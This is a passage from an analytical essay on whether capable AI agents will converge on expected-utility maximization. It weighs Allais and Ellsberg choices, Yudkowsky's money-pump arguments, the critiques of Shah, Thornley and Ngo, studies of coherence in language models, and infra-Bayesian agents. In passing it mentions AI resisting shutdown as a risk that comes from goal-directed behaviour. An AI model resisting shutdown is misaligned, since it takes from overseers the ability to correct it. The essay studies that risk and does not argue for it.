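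The Allais pattern is simple enough to foresee, because researchers have known what to look for since the 1950s. But Yudkowsky allowed an exception for incoherences that do not harm the agent, because it would have no reason to use even a little computing power to remove them. If a capable agent can make Allais's choices without ever losing by them, the argument does not predict that the pattern will disappear.

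He listed other ways in which the argument might fail. Some possible minds may depart from the theory and still be highly capable. There may be a better theory of rational choice that nobody has discovered. Developers might also build a powerful system by running a fixed set of algorithms with enormous computing power and preventing it from modifying itself. In a related entry, he gave a 75% probability that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity's future will have been through strong and general optimization. He wrote that a plan for safe AI should not fail catastrophically if the prediction of coherence is wrong. These claims are much more careful than those in the 2008 posts, in which leaving the Bayesian way always leads to a loss.

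### The view from economics

Economists and computer scientists outside the rationalist community also thought that AIs might fit economic theory better than people do. In *Economic Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Science*, Parkes and Wellman (2015) wrote that AI researchers are trying to build a synthetic *homo economicus*, the perfectly rational agent of economic theory. They called this synthetic agent *machina economicus*. They were describing an ambition of the field, whereas Omohundro predicted what would happen to AIs whatever their designers intended.

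David Parkes thought AIs would have to fall short of full rationality in many complex settings. In *The unintended consequences of rationality*, an interview with Harvard's engineering school, he explained that some problems are too hard for any computer to solve optimally. Researchers had recently found an essentially perfect strategy for one form of poker, but only after decades of work, and only for a restricted two-player game. He thought economists might need new theories to describe AIs that are not fully rational.

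The shortfall Parkes had in mind differs from the Allais pattern. Working out the best play in poker takes enormous computation, while anyone can quickly compare a 33% chance of $27,000 with a 34% chance of $24,000. Limited computing power might keep AIs from being ideal maximizers without excusing violations of independence in such an easy case.

Parkes also discussed AIs that act for people and learn what their users want by watching them choose. He noted that this presupposes that the users choose rationally, and that their choices may not reveal what they ought to prefer. If a user chooses as Allais's subjects did, her AI has to decide whether she has made a mistake or has an unusual attitude to risk. So even an AI that is perfectly consistent about its own goals would face the dispute between Savage and Allais.

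Hanson questioned how much the difference between human and machine rationality matters. In 2008 he and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI on the blog, in a series of posts that later became a book under both their names. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's economic analyses treated AIs as black boxes, cheaper and more numerous than people but otherwise much like them. Hanson replied in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* that economists usually hear the opposite complaint, because unless they have a reason to be more realistic, they assume agents who know everything, are indifferent to risk and make no mental mistakes. He concluded that, to a first approximation, economists can't usually tell whether the agents in their models are humans or AIs.

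Hanson did expect AIs to differ from people in other respects. They could copy themselves, save backups, run at different speeds and trade parts of their minds. They might also reveal their inner workings to prove their honesty, although he warned that self-deception could then move into the process that produces their beliefs. Hanson does not discuss Allais's gambles in his reply, which is compatible with the view that people who make the Allais choices are mistaken. But if economists' simple models already work tolerably well for people despite their mistakes, then knowing that AIs would avoid such mistakes helps us predict their behavior less than Omohundro supposed.

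### Why these writers see an error

Yudkowsky and Omohundro both argue mainly that incoherent preferences make an agent lose something it wants. This is the best documented of the possible explanations for their view, and the only one that could show that the choices are mistaken. Omohundro is just as explicit in his talks that a machine could modify itself, but that explains why it would remove an error, not why the choices are errors.

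Omohundro also gave an evolutionary explanation, that people behave irrationally only in situations that were rare during their evolution. The bird and the bumper illustrate the idea well, but he gave no evidence that it covers the experiments on gambling. Although percentages and lottery tickets are certainly recent, our ancestors must often have faced risks and unknown odds, as when choosing between a reliable source of food and a richer but uncertain one. If people evolved to prefer the reliable source, the preference may have served them well.

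LessWrong readers raised a related problem when they discussed Omohundro's paper. One argued that some biases seem to be useful, because people who deceive themselves can mislead others without giving themselves away. Another answered that a system able to redesign itself would do better to become a good liar and keep its own beliefs accurate. That answer may be right about self-deception, but it shows that a bias can serve a purpose, and that a system which removes the bias may need another way to serve that purpose.

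Psychology clearly influenced Yudkowsky. He writes on his website that probability theory and decision theory supply "the formal math", while research on cognitive biases has shown how people think in practice. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 article encouraged this division, and his first post on Allais lists only that article and Allais's own as references. He probably took the formal standard from the psychologists along with their findings. But he did more than repeat their verdict, because his penny game is an argument for independence and the 1979 article offers none.

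On the same website, he also describes a mission to apply this knowledge to life. A community that set out to overcome bias had some incentive to classify puzzling choices as biases, which its members could try to correct. This may have made the error reading more attractive to them, but that is speculation. Neither Yudkowsky nor Omohundro gives it as a reason, and it doesn't affect whether their arguments are sound.

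The community never fully agreed with Yudkowsky. The first post drew about 145 comments, many of them critical. Some readers thought the stress of gambling should count in the decision, and others said that an argument about repeated trades can't show what is wrong with a single choice. One commenter suggested that when people's behaviour conflicts with the axioms, "perhaps they know something the mathematician doesn't". Other readers found Yudkowsky's argument decisive, and one asked why anyone who had seen how she could lose money would stand by her original choices.

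Later disagreement shifted from human choices to predictions about AI. *Contra “Strong Coherence”* objects that humans and other animals lack the kind of coherence that many AI risk scenarios assume. Conjecture's *Biases are engines of cognition* argues that human general intelligence is itself built out of biases.

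## The critics: human choice as evidence against maximization as a model of intelligence

Omohundro and Yudkowsky began with an ideal agent and asked how people fall short of it. Critics of maximization begin with people, who do science, run governments and build machines while choosing in the ways Allais and Ellsberg described. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. Human beings are the clearest known case of general intelligence.
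2. Human beings do not maximize expected utility.
3. So general intelligence does not require maximizing expected utility, and may not even tend towards it.

### What the argument establishes

The first premise is hard to deny. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales defines an artificial general intelligence as an AI system at least as cognitively capable as humans, so humans meet its standard of capability by definition. But they may only just meet it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humans are probably the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilization.

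Whether the second premise is true depends on how closely choices must fit the theory. About half of Conlisk's subjects answered Allais's question as a maximizer could, but a maximizer has to be consistent across all her choices, and many people who pass one test would presumably fail another. A defender can say that people roughly maximize, but Kanazawa (2021) rejects even that in *Economics and Epicycles*. Economists amended the theory when they learned that people avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses, and again when they learned that gamblers playing with their recent winnings do the reverse. Kanazawa compares these amendments to the epicycles astronomers added to keep the Earth at the centre of the universe, and wants to discard the rational actor as a model of human behaviour.

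If both premises are true, general intelligence does not require maximization, whether or not the human choices are mistakes. Few defenders would dispute this, and Yudkowsky himself did not expect any real agent to be perfectly coherent.

The claim that intelligence does not even tend towards maximization is much harder to support, because humans are a single species and one data point cannot show a trend. Intelligent people make many kinds of mistake that better reasoners make less often. Kanazawa also reports that ants and locusts share many human biases. If so, those biases are unlikely to be what makes people intelligent, and a more capable agent might lose them without losing anything else. Critics therefore need either evidence that violations persist as ability rises or a reason to think intelligence works in some other way. The psychologists Herbert Simon and Gerd Gigerenzer offered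 such a reason.

### Simon on satisficing

Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, complained in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that economists had given their rational agent knowledge and computing power that no organism has. He proposed that people look for an option that is good enough and stop when they find one, which he later called satisficing. Someone selling a house might decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. She doesn't need to know or compare all the offers she might get. She raises her target if acceptable offers are easy to find and lowers it if they are hard to find.

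A maximizer can behave exactly like Simon's seller and differ only in how she arrives at her target. Suppose each offer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000, and waiting for another one costs $2,000. In thousands of dollars, a seller who has an offer of r gains an average of (100 − r)²/200 from one more offer, before subtracting the cost of waiting. That gain equals the cost when r = 80, so the maximizer accepts the first offer of at least $80,000.

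Simon would reply that real sellers don't know the distribution of offers, and that working out how long to search also takes effort. That is a good reason to expect any agent with limits to rely on targets and rules of thumb, but it is less clear that such an agent will violate the axioms. A person who only wants to win at least 100 million francs will choose A, because it guarantees that much, and then C, because 11% is more than 10%. If her target is 500 million, she will choose B and D. Either pair fits a utility function that jumps at the target. An intelligent agent can therefore satisfice instead of calculating expected utilities, but satisficing in its simplest form does not produce the Allais pattern.

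### Gigerenzer's simple rules

Gigerenzer went further, claiming that simple rules can beat complicated ones even when thinking takes no time or effort. With his best-known rule, take-the-best, a person chooses between two options using the most reliable clue that distinguishes them.

Suppose someone wants to know which of two German cities is larger. She checks whether either is the national capital, then whether either has hosted a major trade exposition, then whether either has a football team in the top league. If only one city has a team, she names that city and stops. She ignores the six remaining, less reliable clues, including whether the city has a university. A multiple regression, the standard statistical method, would weigh all nine.

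Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein compared these methods on 20 real data sets in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999), covering subjects such as house prices and school drop-out rates. They fitted each method to half the cases and tested it on the other half.

| Method | Clues used, on average | Correct on the fitted half | Correct on the new half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
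| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression did better on the cases it had already seen and worse on new ones. A method's error comes partly from bias, a consistent tendency to be wrong in one direction, and partly from variance, how much its answers depend on the particular cases it learned from. A regression that estimates many weights from few cases picks up accidents of the sample, which a cruder rule is less able to do.

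This is a real discovery about prediction, but it doesn't count for much against expected utility. The theory doesn't require anyone to use regression, and a maximizer who had seen the table would use take-the-best. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference under Extreme Priors* (2018) that rules like this one behave like statistical models with extremely strong prior assumptions. Models with moderately strong assumptions, which don't ignore information as the heuristics do, usually predicted better than either the heuristics or ordinary regression.

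Another rule from Gigerenzer's group does produce Allais's choices. Eduard Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig proposed it in *The Priority Heuristic* (2006). When choosing between gambles with gains, a person first compares the worst outcomes. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest prize, she takes the gamble with the better one. Otherwise she compares the chances of getting the worst outcome and, if they differ by at least ten percentage points, takes the gamble with the lower chance. If they don't, she takes the gamble with the larger top prize.

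In Allais's first choice, the worst outcomes are 100 million francs for A and nothing for B. The difference exceeds 50 million, a tenth of the largest prize, so she takes A. In the second choice, both gambles can pay nothing, and the chances of that, 89% for C and 90% for D, are too close to matter, so she compares the top prizes and takes D. The rule also predicts both of Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio choices, without weighting probabilities or multiplying.

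But Allais's defence doesn't cover people who choose this way, because he required a rational person to rank her options consistently, and this rule can rank them in a circle. Take a 30% chance of $50, a 37% chance of $45 and a 44% chance of $40. The rule favours the $50 gamble over the $45 one and the $45 gamble over the $40 one, because the chances in each pair are less than ten points apart. Yet it favours the $40 gamble over the $50 one, because their chances are 14 points apart. The rule has also had trouble as a description of how people choose, since Michael Birnbaum and others later found gambles where most people choose against it.

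### The 1996 exchange

Gigerenzer had also criticized Kahneman and Tversky's research on probability, and the two sides debated it in *Psychological Review* in 1996. A central example was Linda, a fictional philosophy graduate who cared strongly about social justice. Most people judge Linda more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

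Gigerenzer denied that the answer is clearly an error. Some statisticians apply probability only to repeatable events, so for them the probability that one woman is a bank teller has no meaning. In a 1988 experiment by Klaus Fiedler, the share of people giving the impossible ordering fell from 91% to 22% when the question asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. Gigerenzer also thought that explanations such as "representativeness" were too vague to be proved wrong, since psychologists can apply them to almost any result afterwards.

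Kahneman and Tversky replied in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions* that they had themselves reported the effect of frequencies in 1983, and that other biases persist when questions are about frequencies. They rejected the idea that there is no standard for judging the probabilities of single cases. A particular patient is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and most people would consider it a mistake to deny this, whether or not anyone can put a number on either probability. They answered the charge that representativeness is vague by pointing out that experimenters can measure it separately, by asking other people how closely a description resembles a category.

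Kahneman and Tversky had the stronger argument about norms. People who get the frequency version right are applying the same rule they break in the other version, which suggests that they accept it. Gigerenzer's evidence is more useful as a warning that a high error rate may be due to the question rather than the person. Neither point applies neatly to Allais. His gambles can be drawn from numbered tickets, so even a strict frequentist can accept their probabilities, and the dispute is about a preference.

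Gigerenzer's general position, which he calls ecological rationality, is that a rule should be judged by how well it works in the environment where people use it, not by whether it agrees with axioms. Applying this standard requires specifying the environment and what counts as success, and Kanazawa complains that Gigerenzer never explains which ancestral problems the rules evolved to solve. Anyone using it to defend Allais's subjects must also show that their choices lead to good results. If accepting a lower expected payoff for certainty reliably leaves people worse off, then it is a mistake by Gigerenzer's standard too.

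### Resource rationality

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths tried to reconcile the two traditions in *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020). They start from the mental operations that a mind with given limits could carry out, and look for the one with the highest value of

expected utility of the resulting choices − cost of the time and computation used.

We should then expect a mind that uses its effort well to show bias. Suppose a person has evidence that makes one of two options 70% likely to be right, but can use that evidence only by imagining possible cases, one at a time. If she imagines a single case and follows it, she is right 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. With three cases and a majority vote, she is right about 61% of the time, and with unlimited cases, 70%. If imagining a case and carrying out a decision each take one unit of time, she gets 0.29 right answers per unit with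 one case and only 0.15 with three. Edward Vul and colleagues concluded more generally in *One and Done?* (2014) that a hurried mind often does best with very few such samples.

But sampling alone would not explain why people choose A. Someone who imagines ten draws from gamble B has about a 90% chance of never picturing the 1% case in which she wins nothing, so B would usually look better to her. Lieder, Griffiths and Ming Hsu proposed in 2018 that people deliberately oversample extreme outcomes because overlooking a disaster can do great harm. That could lead people to give the 1% chance more weight. But the arithmetic in Allais's gambles is simple, so on the resource-rational account the choice has to be a habit carried over from harder problems.

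Resource rationality helps critics defend people from the charge of stupidity and argue that an intelligent agent need not behave like a maximizer. But it mostly supports their opponents' forecast about AI, because its standard is still expected utility, minus a penalty for computation. If the penalty shrinks and the problem stays the same, the best available method comes closer to full maximization. Critics can answer that capable agents also take on harder problems, so they would always use shortcuts, though on different problems.

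Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) use the ideal in this way for machines in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, treating the axioms of decision theory and probability as descriptions of an ideal solution and departures from them as clues to how a system works. For example, GPT-4's probability judgments break the rules of probability in much the same pattern as people's. The axioms can serve this purpose even if no actual mind satisfies them.

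### Shah and Grace on coherence

Critics within AI safety have mostly left human choices aside and attacked the theoretical reasons for expecting machines to maximize. Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, pointed out that any behaviour whatever maximizes some utility function. Take everything an agent would do in every possible situation, and let h stand for the history so far and a for an action. Then define

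U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

A utility function can be defined to give the highest possible score to whatever an agent does at each step. Even a robot that only twitches maximizes such a function, and nobody can exploit the robot, because it has nothing it wants to keep. So knowing that an AI maximizes some utility function doesn't tell us whether it has goals, and the dangers that worry Omohundro, such as resisting shutdown, come from goals.

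The construction also affects the argument from human intelligence. If utility can depend on the history of choices, someone who takes A and D is a maximizer too, because her utility function can reward taking A and D. The premise that people don't maximize is true only if utility must depend on something narrower, like the money they end up with. The forecast about AI also needs such a restriction. Broome had seen the danger of unlimited redescription in the debate over Allais, and here it makes both sides' claims empty until they say what utility can depend on.

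Shah accepted that people will probably build AIs with goals, but he considered this a fact about people, not a consequence of the theorems. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, called the argument technically sound but objected that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. A defender can also say that training favors some utility functions over others. If developers reward a system for results, training will remove a preference for driving in circles, even though driving in circles maximizes some utility function.

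*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* agrees with Shah and describes agents more useful than the twitching robot. One copies a highly profitable trader whenever the trader's next move is legal and otherwise makes no trade. Another plays superhuman chess but considers only legal moves, so it never tries to hack its opponent. Both maximize a utility function without trying to control the world. The essay concedes that they may cost more to train, because profit is easier to grade than the conduct that produced it. It concludes that people should argue directly about which agents are easier to build, more competitive and more stable, instead of appealing to a theorem.

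In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defended a weaker version of the original claim. An observer may be able to rationalize an incoherent agent's behaviour as coherent. A person who keeps paying to swap pizza toppings until she is back at the first one might love the swapping itself, but usually she just wants pizza and is wasting her money. An incoherent agent is under some pressure to change, and Grace thought the changes would tend to make it more goal-directed.

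Grace has also asked whether an incoherent agent has any reason of its own to become coherent. Suppose it values an apple at exactly $1 and also at exactly $2. It then values $1 as much as $2, so when a trader takes a dollar from it, it has lost nothing by one of its standards. It could repair its preferences, but by the same standards it could just as well make them worse. Grace observed that people seem to become more coherent over time, and she wanted an explanation that would also apply to unfamiliar minds.

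This puzzle is serious for an agent whose valuations contradict each other outright, but those of Allais's prudent person don't. A rule like Buchak's ranks all gambles consistently and always ranks more money above less. If the prudent person's choices led to a certain loss, she would recognize it and have an ordinary reason to avoid it.

### Thornley on the missing theorem

Writers on AI risk often cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that an agent must act as an expected utility maximizer or else sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, examined the theorems they cite and found that none proves this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage derive maximization from axioms, without reference to losses. The Dutch book theorems concern certain losses, but they constrain only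 an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

Completeness is the first half of the ordering condition. It requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Thornley illustrates how this can fail with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither and still not be indifferent. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg with the dollar to the album. If she still has no preference after the dollar is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

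Thornley argues that an agent with gaps can avoid exploitation by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. Suppose the agent prefers A to a slightly worse version, A−, but has a gap between B and each of them. Without the policy, it could swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up worse off than it started. With the policy, it refuses A− after giving up A. The policy never makes the agent act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades. Thornley also accuses Omohundro of overlooking completeness altogether.

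In the comments, a defender objected that by this standard nobody could talk about voting impossibility theorems either, since Arrow's theorem also rests on assumptions that people can reject. Thornley replied that his complaint didn't depend on the label, because writers had described a false claim as a proven result. A follow-up post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the supposed theorem more precisely and proves that it fails in general.

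John Wentworth and David Lorell made a more substantial reply in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They argued that an agent with gaps in its preferences can often do better by its own standards if it commits in advance to a way of filling them. Suppose an agent prefers good tea to plain tea and good coffee to plain coffee, but has a gap between any tea and any coffee. Half the time it will hold plain tea and get an offer of good coffee, and half the time it will hold plain coffee and get an offer of good tea. If it keeps what it has, it always gets a plain drink. If it commits to accepting either offer, it has the same chances of tea and coffee, but the drink is always good. An agent that makes enough such commitments will behave as though its preferences were complete.

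Thornley is right about the theorems, and his correction matters because the word "theorem" had made a forecast look like mathematics. His protective policy does less for Allais's subjects. A person who prefers A to B and D to C has a preference in each choice, so she violates independence, not completeness. Thornley points out that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's money pumps for independence, the most careful available, assume completeness, but this doesn't protect someone whose preferences are complete.

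### Ngo and Yudkowsky on the evidence

In September 2021, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who doubted that advanced AI would be as dangerous as Yudkowsky expected, debated the question with him at length. They disagreed about how much people reveal about intelligence in general. Ngo argued that people pursue goals in the world partly because evolution shaped them in places where they "had to run around surviving all day". He thought AIs trained differently might understand the world better than people do but be much less inclined to act on it. Yudkowsky replied that understanding the world and acting on it have more in common than Ngo supposed. He argued that training a system to drive red cars very well also makes it nearly able to drive blue ones.

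Ngo's point also limits what critics can conclude. If human goals reflect human evolution, human violations of expected utility theory may reflect it too, and AIs need not share those goals or those violations.

In Ngo and Yudkowsky's second conversation, Ngo asked which successful predictions expected utility theory had made. Yudkowsky cited the Apollo programme, in which minds that evolved for life on the savanna got people to the Moon. He thinks this suggests a simple underlying structure that carries over to new problems. In his view, the theory also predicts that people want some things more than others, think some events more likely than others, and combine the two when they choose. He said these predictions are easy to overlook because they are so obvious.

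Ngo thought that almost any theory could explain what everyone already knew. He wanted predictions made in advance, because people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits old data. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection and humans are the only two major data points on general optimization, and that one has to reason from them as well as one can. Ngo replied that, with so little data available, it was a major omission for a theory of intelligent agency not to have predicted anything new about it.

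Neither man relied on the Allais and Ellsberg patterns, which fit awkwardly into this exchange. They are among the few cases where expected utility theory makes a precise prediction about people that common sense doesn't, and for many people the prediction fails. The Apollo program supports only the loose claim that people weigh values by likelihoods. Prudent people following Buchak's rule also do this, and could have reached the Moon too. Choosing between her rule and expected utility requires evidence about exactly how people combine values and likelihoods, which Allais supplied.

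When Ngo suggested that people often follow ideas like honour without seeing them as means to anything, Yudkowsky called this a defect in people's awareness of their own structure and "not a departure from consequentialist structure". He suggested that anyone who doubts expected utility theory take a few dozen agents, including people, whose choices supposedly can't fit it, and work out how to pump money from each. As in his posts on Allais, his confidence rests on the claim that such choices always leave the agent open to a loss.

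### Measurements on language models

Since 2025, researchers have begun to measure coherence in AI systems directly. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein's earlier suggestion that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. They asked models the same questions at least 30 times, split the errors into bias and variance, and measured incoherence as the share of the error due to variance. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors are entirely inconsistent scores 1.

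Errors became more incoherent the longer models spent reasoning or acting. Within the Qwen3 family, which ranges up to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones, though that last trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect failures of future AIs to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

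This is some evidence against a general tendency towards coherence, but Allais tested a different property. A model that chose A and D every time would have no variance and would still violate independence. The measure is also a proportion, the share of a model's error that comes from variance. If bias contributes 0.30 to a small model's error and variance 0.10, its incoherence is 25%. A larger model with 0.02 and 0.03 has an incoherence of 60%, although both its bias and its variance are much lower.

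Studies of preferences point the other way. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites findings that larger models have more consistent preferences. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) found that reasoning mattered more than size. The smallest model scored 58.2% for coherence when it reasoned before answering, while two larger versions scored 54.1% and 41.3% without reasoning. These results seem to match what Omohundro and Yudkowsky predicted. But *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* also describes developers training models to behave consistently, for example by teaching them to ignore irrelevant cues in a prompt. When developers train for coherence, finding more of it doesn't show that intelligence produces it on its own.

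### Infra-Bayesianism

The critics' case would be stronger if they could describe an ideal agent that departs from expected utility on purpose. AI safety researchers have described one that makes Ellsberg's choices. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 to solve a problem with the standard ideal agent, which starts with a probability for each of its hypotheses about the world and updates on what it sees. The standard agent's guarantees generally require one of those hypotheses to be true. No agent can meet that condition if its world contains the agent itself and other things too complicated for it to model.

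An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a hypothesis that describes only part of the world. Suppose it sees a stream of digits in which every second digit is 0 and the others follow no pattern it could compute. It can adopt the hypothesis "every second digit is 0, and the rest could be anything". This hypothesis is formally a set of probability distributions, and the agent picks its policy by Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule. If the hypothesis allows the true environment, the agent will do at least as well on average as the worst case it planned for.

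Learning is the difficult part for an agent that judges bets by their worst case. Suppose that in Ellsberg's 90-ball urn, yellow pays $100 whatever the agent does. Before the draw, the agent plans to bet on black if it hears that the ball isn't yellow. That plan amounts to bet IV and wins with probability 2/3, while planning to bet on red amounts to bet III and might win with a probability of only 1/3. If the agent then hears that the ball isn't yellow and simply updates each distribution in its set, the chance of red lies between 1/3 and 1 and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3. The worst case is now better for red, so the agent abandons its plan.

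Kosoy and Appel prevent this by having the agent record what its plan would have earned in the cases it has ruled out. For each q, the agent keeps the original weights, 1/3 for red and q for black, and adds the 2/3 − q that it would have won on yellow.

| Bet after hearing "not yellow" | Value for a given q | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 + (2/3 − q) = 1 − q | 1/3 |
| Black | q + (2/3 − q) = 2/3 | 2/3 |

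The agent sticks with black. If yellow pays nothing, there is nothing to add, so it bets on red, which matches bet I. The agent therefore makes both of Ellsberg's choices and keeps to them when it learns more.

This undermines the assumption that a well-designed agent would never show the Ellsberg pattern. The agent shows it for a reason that applies to any mind smaller than its world, however much computing power it has. But infra-Bayesianism describes how someone might design an agent, and does not predict what training will produce. Like the worst-case rule it builds on, it also does not account for the Allais pattern. And to stay consistent, the agent must do something Samuelson would have rejected: even after it learns that the ball isn't yellow, its choice between red and black still depends on what yellow would have paid.

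## Does violating the independence axiom cost an agent anything?

Yudkowsky's claim that every departure from expected utility leaves an agent worse off rests on a game played for pennies. In that game, three kinds of player who share the preferences he called incoherent can get three different results, depending on how they plan.

### The penny game

At noon, someone rolls a hundred-sided die. If it shows more than 34, the game ends and the player wins nothing. Otherwise, at five past twelve, her prize depends on a switch. At setting A, she gets $24,000. At setting B, she gets $27,000 unless a 34-sided die shows 34, in which case she gets nothing. The switch starts at A. She can pay a penny to move it before noon, and another penny to move it after.

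Before noon, A gives a 34% chance of $24,000 and B a 33% chance of $27,000. She prefers B, so she pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the die then shows 12, she must choose between $24,000 for certain and a 33/34 chance of $27,000. She now prefers the certain sum, so she pays another penny to move the switch back.

Yudkowsky's player loses two cents in the 34% of games that continue past noon and one cent in the other 66%, for an average of 1.34 cents. She goes wrong because she would have been better off leaving the switch alone, whatever the die showed. Losing one cent is not by itself a sign of error, because a consistent person who prefers B throughout would also pay a penny to switch and lose it whenever the game ended at noon.

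Her loss also depends on where the switch starts. If it starts at B, she leaves it there before noon and pays one penny to move it to A if the game continues. She has abandoned the plan she preferred, but no other course would have left her better off on every roll of the dice. So changing her mind halfway guarantees a loss only if someone has arranged the game to profit from it.

### Three players with the same preferences

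Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, distinguishes two kinds of shortsighted agent. A myopic agent treats each choice as the only one it will ever make, while a naive agent picks the best plan available without considering whether it will carry the plan out. Both kinds of agent pay in the penny game.

One of Yudkowsky's readers described a player who looks ahead. She knows she would move the switch back after noon, so she doesn't pay to move it before then. A third player follows resolute choice, a theory the philosopher Edward McClennen set out in 1990. She chooses the best plan at the start and keeps to it, even if she would have chosen differently at the later decision without a plan.

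| Player | Before noon | If the game continues | Her chance of a prize | Pennies paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortsighted | Moves the switch to B | Moves it back to A | 34% chance of $24,000 | 1 or 2 |
| Foresighted | Leaves it at A | Leaves it at A | 34% chance of $24,000 | 0 |
| Resolute | Moves it to B | Leaves it at B | 33% chance of $27,000 | 1 |

The shortsighted player loses by any standard that counts more money as better. The foresighted player keeps her pennies but ends up with the gamble she liked less before noon, which is also worth $750 less on average. By the preferences she will have if the game continues, she has lost nothing. The resolute player pays a penny and gets the gamble she wanted before noon, but after the roll she passes up a certain $24,000 that she would have taken if someone had offered her the same choice on its own.

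Only the shortsighted player pays money and gets nothing for it, and she is a poor model of a capable agent. Gustafsson himself finds such money pumps unconvincing unless the victim knows from the start which offers are coming, because losing money to someone who knows more than you is not a sign of irrationality.

### Machina's objection

The foresighted player expects to choose after noon as if the first roll had never happened. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, objected that a person who violates independence need not do this. After the first roll, she has run a 66% risk of getting nothing. She escaped that outcome, but in Machina's view the risk is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", and can still affect her preferences. At one minute past noon she still sees B as part of the gamble she chose, so she still prefers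 it and does not pay a second penny. She acts as the resolute player does, but has no temptation to resist.

The case for independence depends on the assumption Machina attacks. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond argued that, given some technical conditions, an agent must satisfy the axiom if it always carries out its plans and judges each choice only by what can still happen. Machina keeps the first requirement but gives up the second. The second requirement extends to choices over time an idea that violators already reject in a single choice, namely that what happens in one event doesn't affect what is worth having in another.

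Samuelson's question also applies here. Once the die has shown 12, why should it matter that it might have shown 80? Machina's view allows two people who want the same things and face the same prospects to choose differently because one has come through the first roll and the other has just arrived. It also requires a person to remember the risks she has run. Unless she counts every risk in her life, she has to say where the present gamble began.

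Still, past chances sometimes matter. In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson discuss someone who tosses a coin to decide which of two equally deserving people will receive something they cannot share. She has a good reason to respect the result, even though her belief that a toss is fairer than simply choosing one of them might seem to support tossing again. If she tossed again whenever the first person won, his overall chance would be only one quarter and the other's three quarters.

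This example supports Machina's general point better than it supports the choices of Allais's subjects. The coin gave both people a fair chance, which is still a reason to accept the result. The player gains nothing obviously comparable from the 66% risk of winning nothing. She might say that she cares about the gamble as a whole, but that only restates the preference in dispute.

Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, argues that both sides need to say what the person's ends are. Suppose her preferences among gambles are themselves ends. If only the gambles still open to her count, the foresighted player serves her ends at every moment, and the fact that she once had different options is no criticism of her. If the original gambles still count, as Machina holds, she should keep the switch at B. Neither standard gives her a reason to adopt preferences that satisfy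 independence.

Now suppose that the player values only outcomes as ends, and that her preferences among gambles are just means to good outcomes. Then a sure loss of money is a real failure. But Thoma argues that the player then need not follow a later preference for the safe option when doing so would lead to the loss. She can avoid the loss and still violate independence.

If security is an end in itself, as the first half of this argument holds, a person who wants it badly enough could reasonably take a guaranteed result that is worse than the alternative in every possible case. Thoma points out that even dominance, the rule against such choices, then lacks a general defence. Allais insisted on dominance, so he needed some limit on how much a rational person may give up for security.

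### Gustafsson's money pump

The foresighted player avoids Yudkowsky's trap, but not one that Gustafsson describes. To illustrate it with Kahneman and Tversky's numbers, suppose she owns a ticket with a 25% chance of surviving a first draw and, if it survives, an 80% chance of winning $4,000, which makes her overall chance of winning 20%. She prefers this ticket to a 25% chance of $3,000, but she also prefers a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000.

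Before the first draw, a trader offers to go away if she pays him $10. If she refuses and the ticket survives the draw, he will offer her $3,000 for it, and she knows she would accept. Refusing to pay therefore amounts to exchanging her ticket for a 25% chance of $3,000, which she likes less. If she minds the exchange enough, she pays the $10, even though she could have kept the ticket for nothing by refusing both offers.

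Under Buchak's rule, with utility equal to money and the weighting function that produced this pattern of choices earlier, the agent values the ticket at $480 and a 25% chance of $3,000 at $468.75. She would therefore pay the trader up to $11.25 to avoid an offer that she is free to decline.

The argument needs several assumptions:

- She predicts her own later choices and acts on the prediction.
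- When she prefers one thing to another, there is some small sum she would pay to get it.
- A rational person who knows what offers are coming does not pay for something she could keep by walking away from all of them.
- What it is rational to choose at any point depends only on what can still happen.
- If a set of preferences forces someone to act irrationally in one possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

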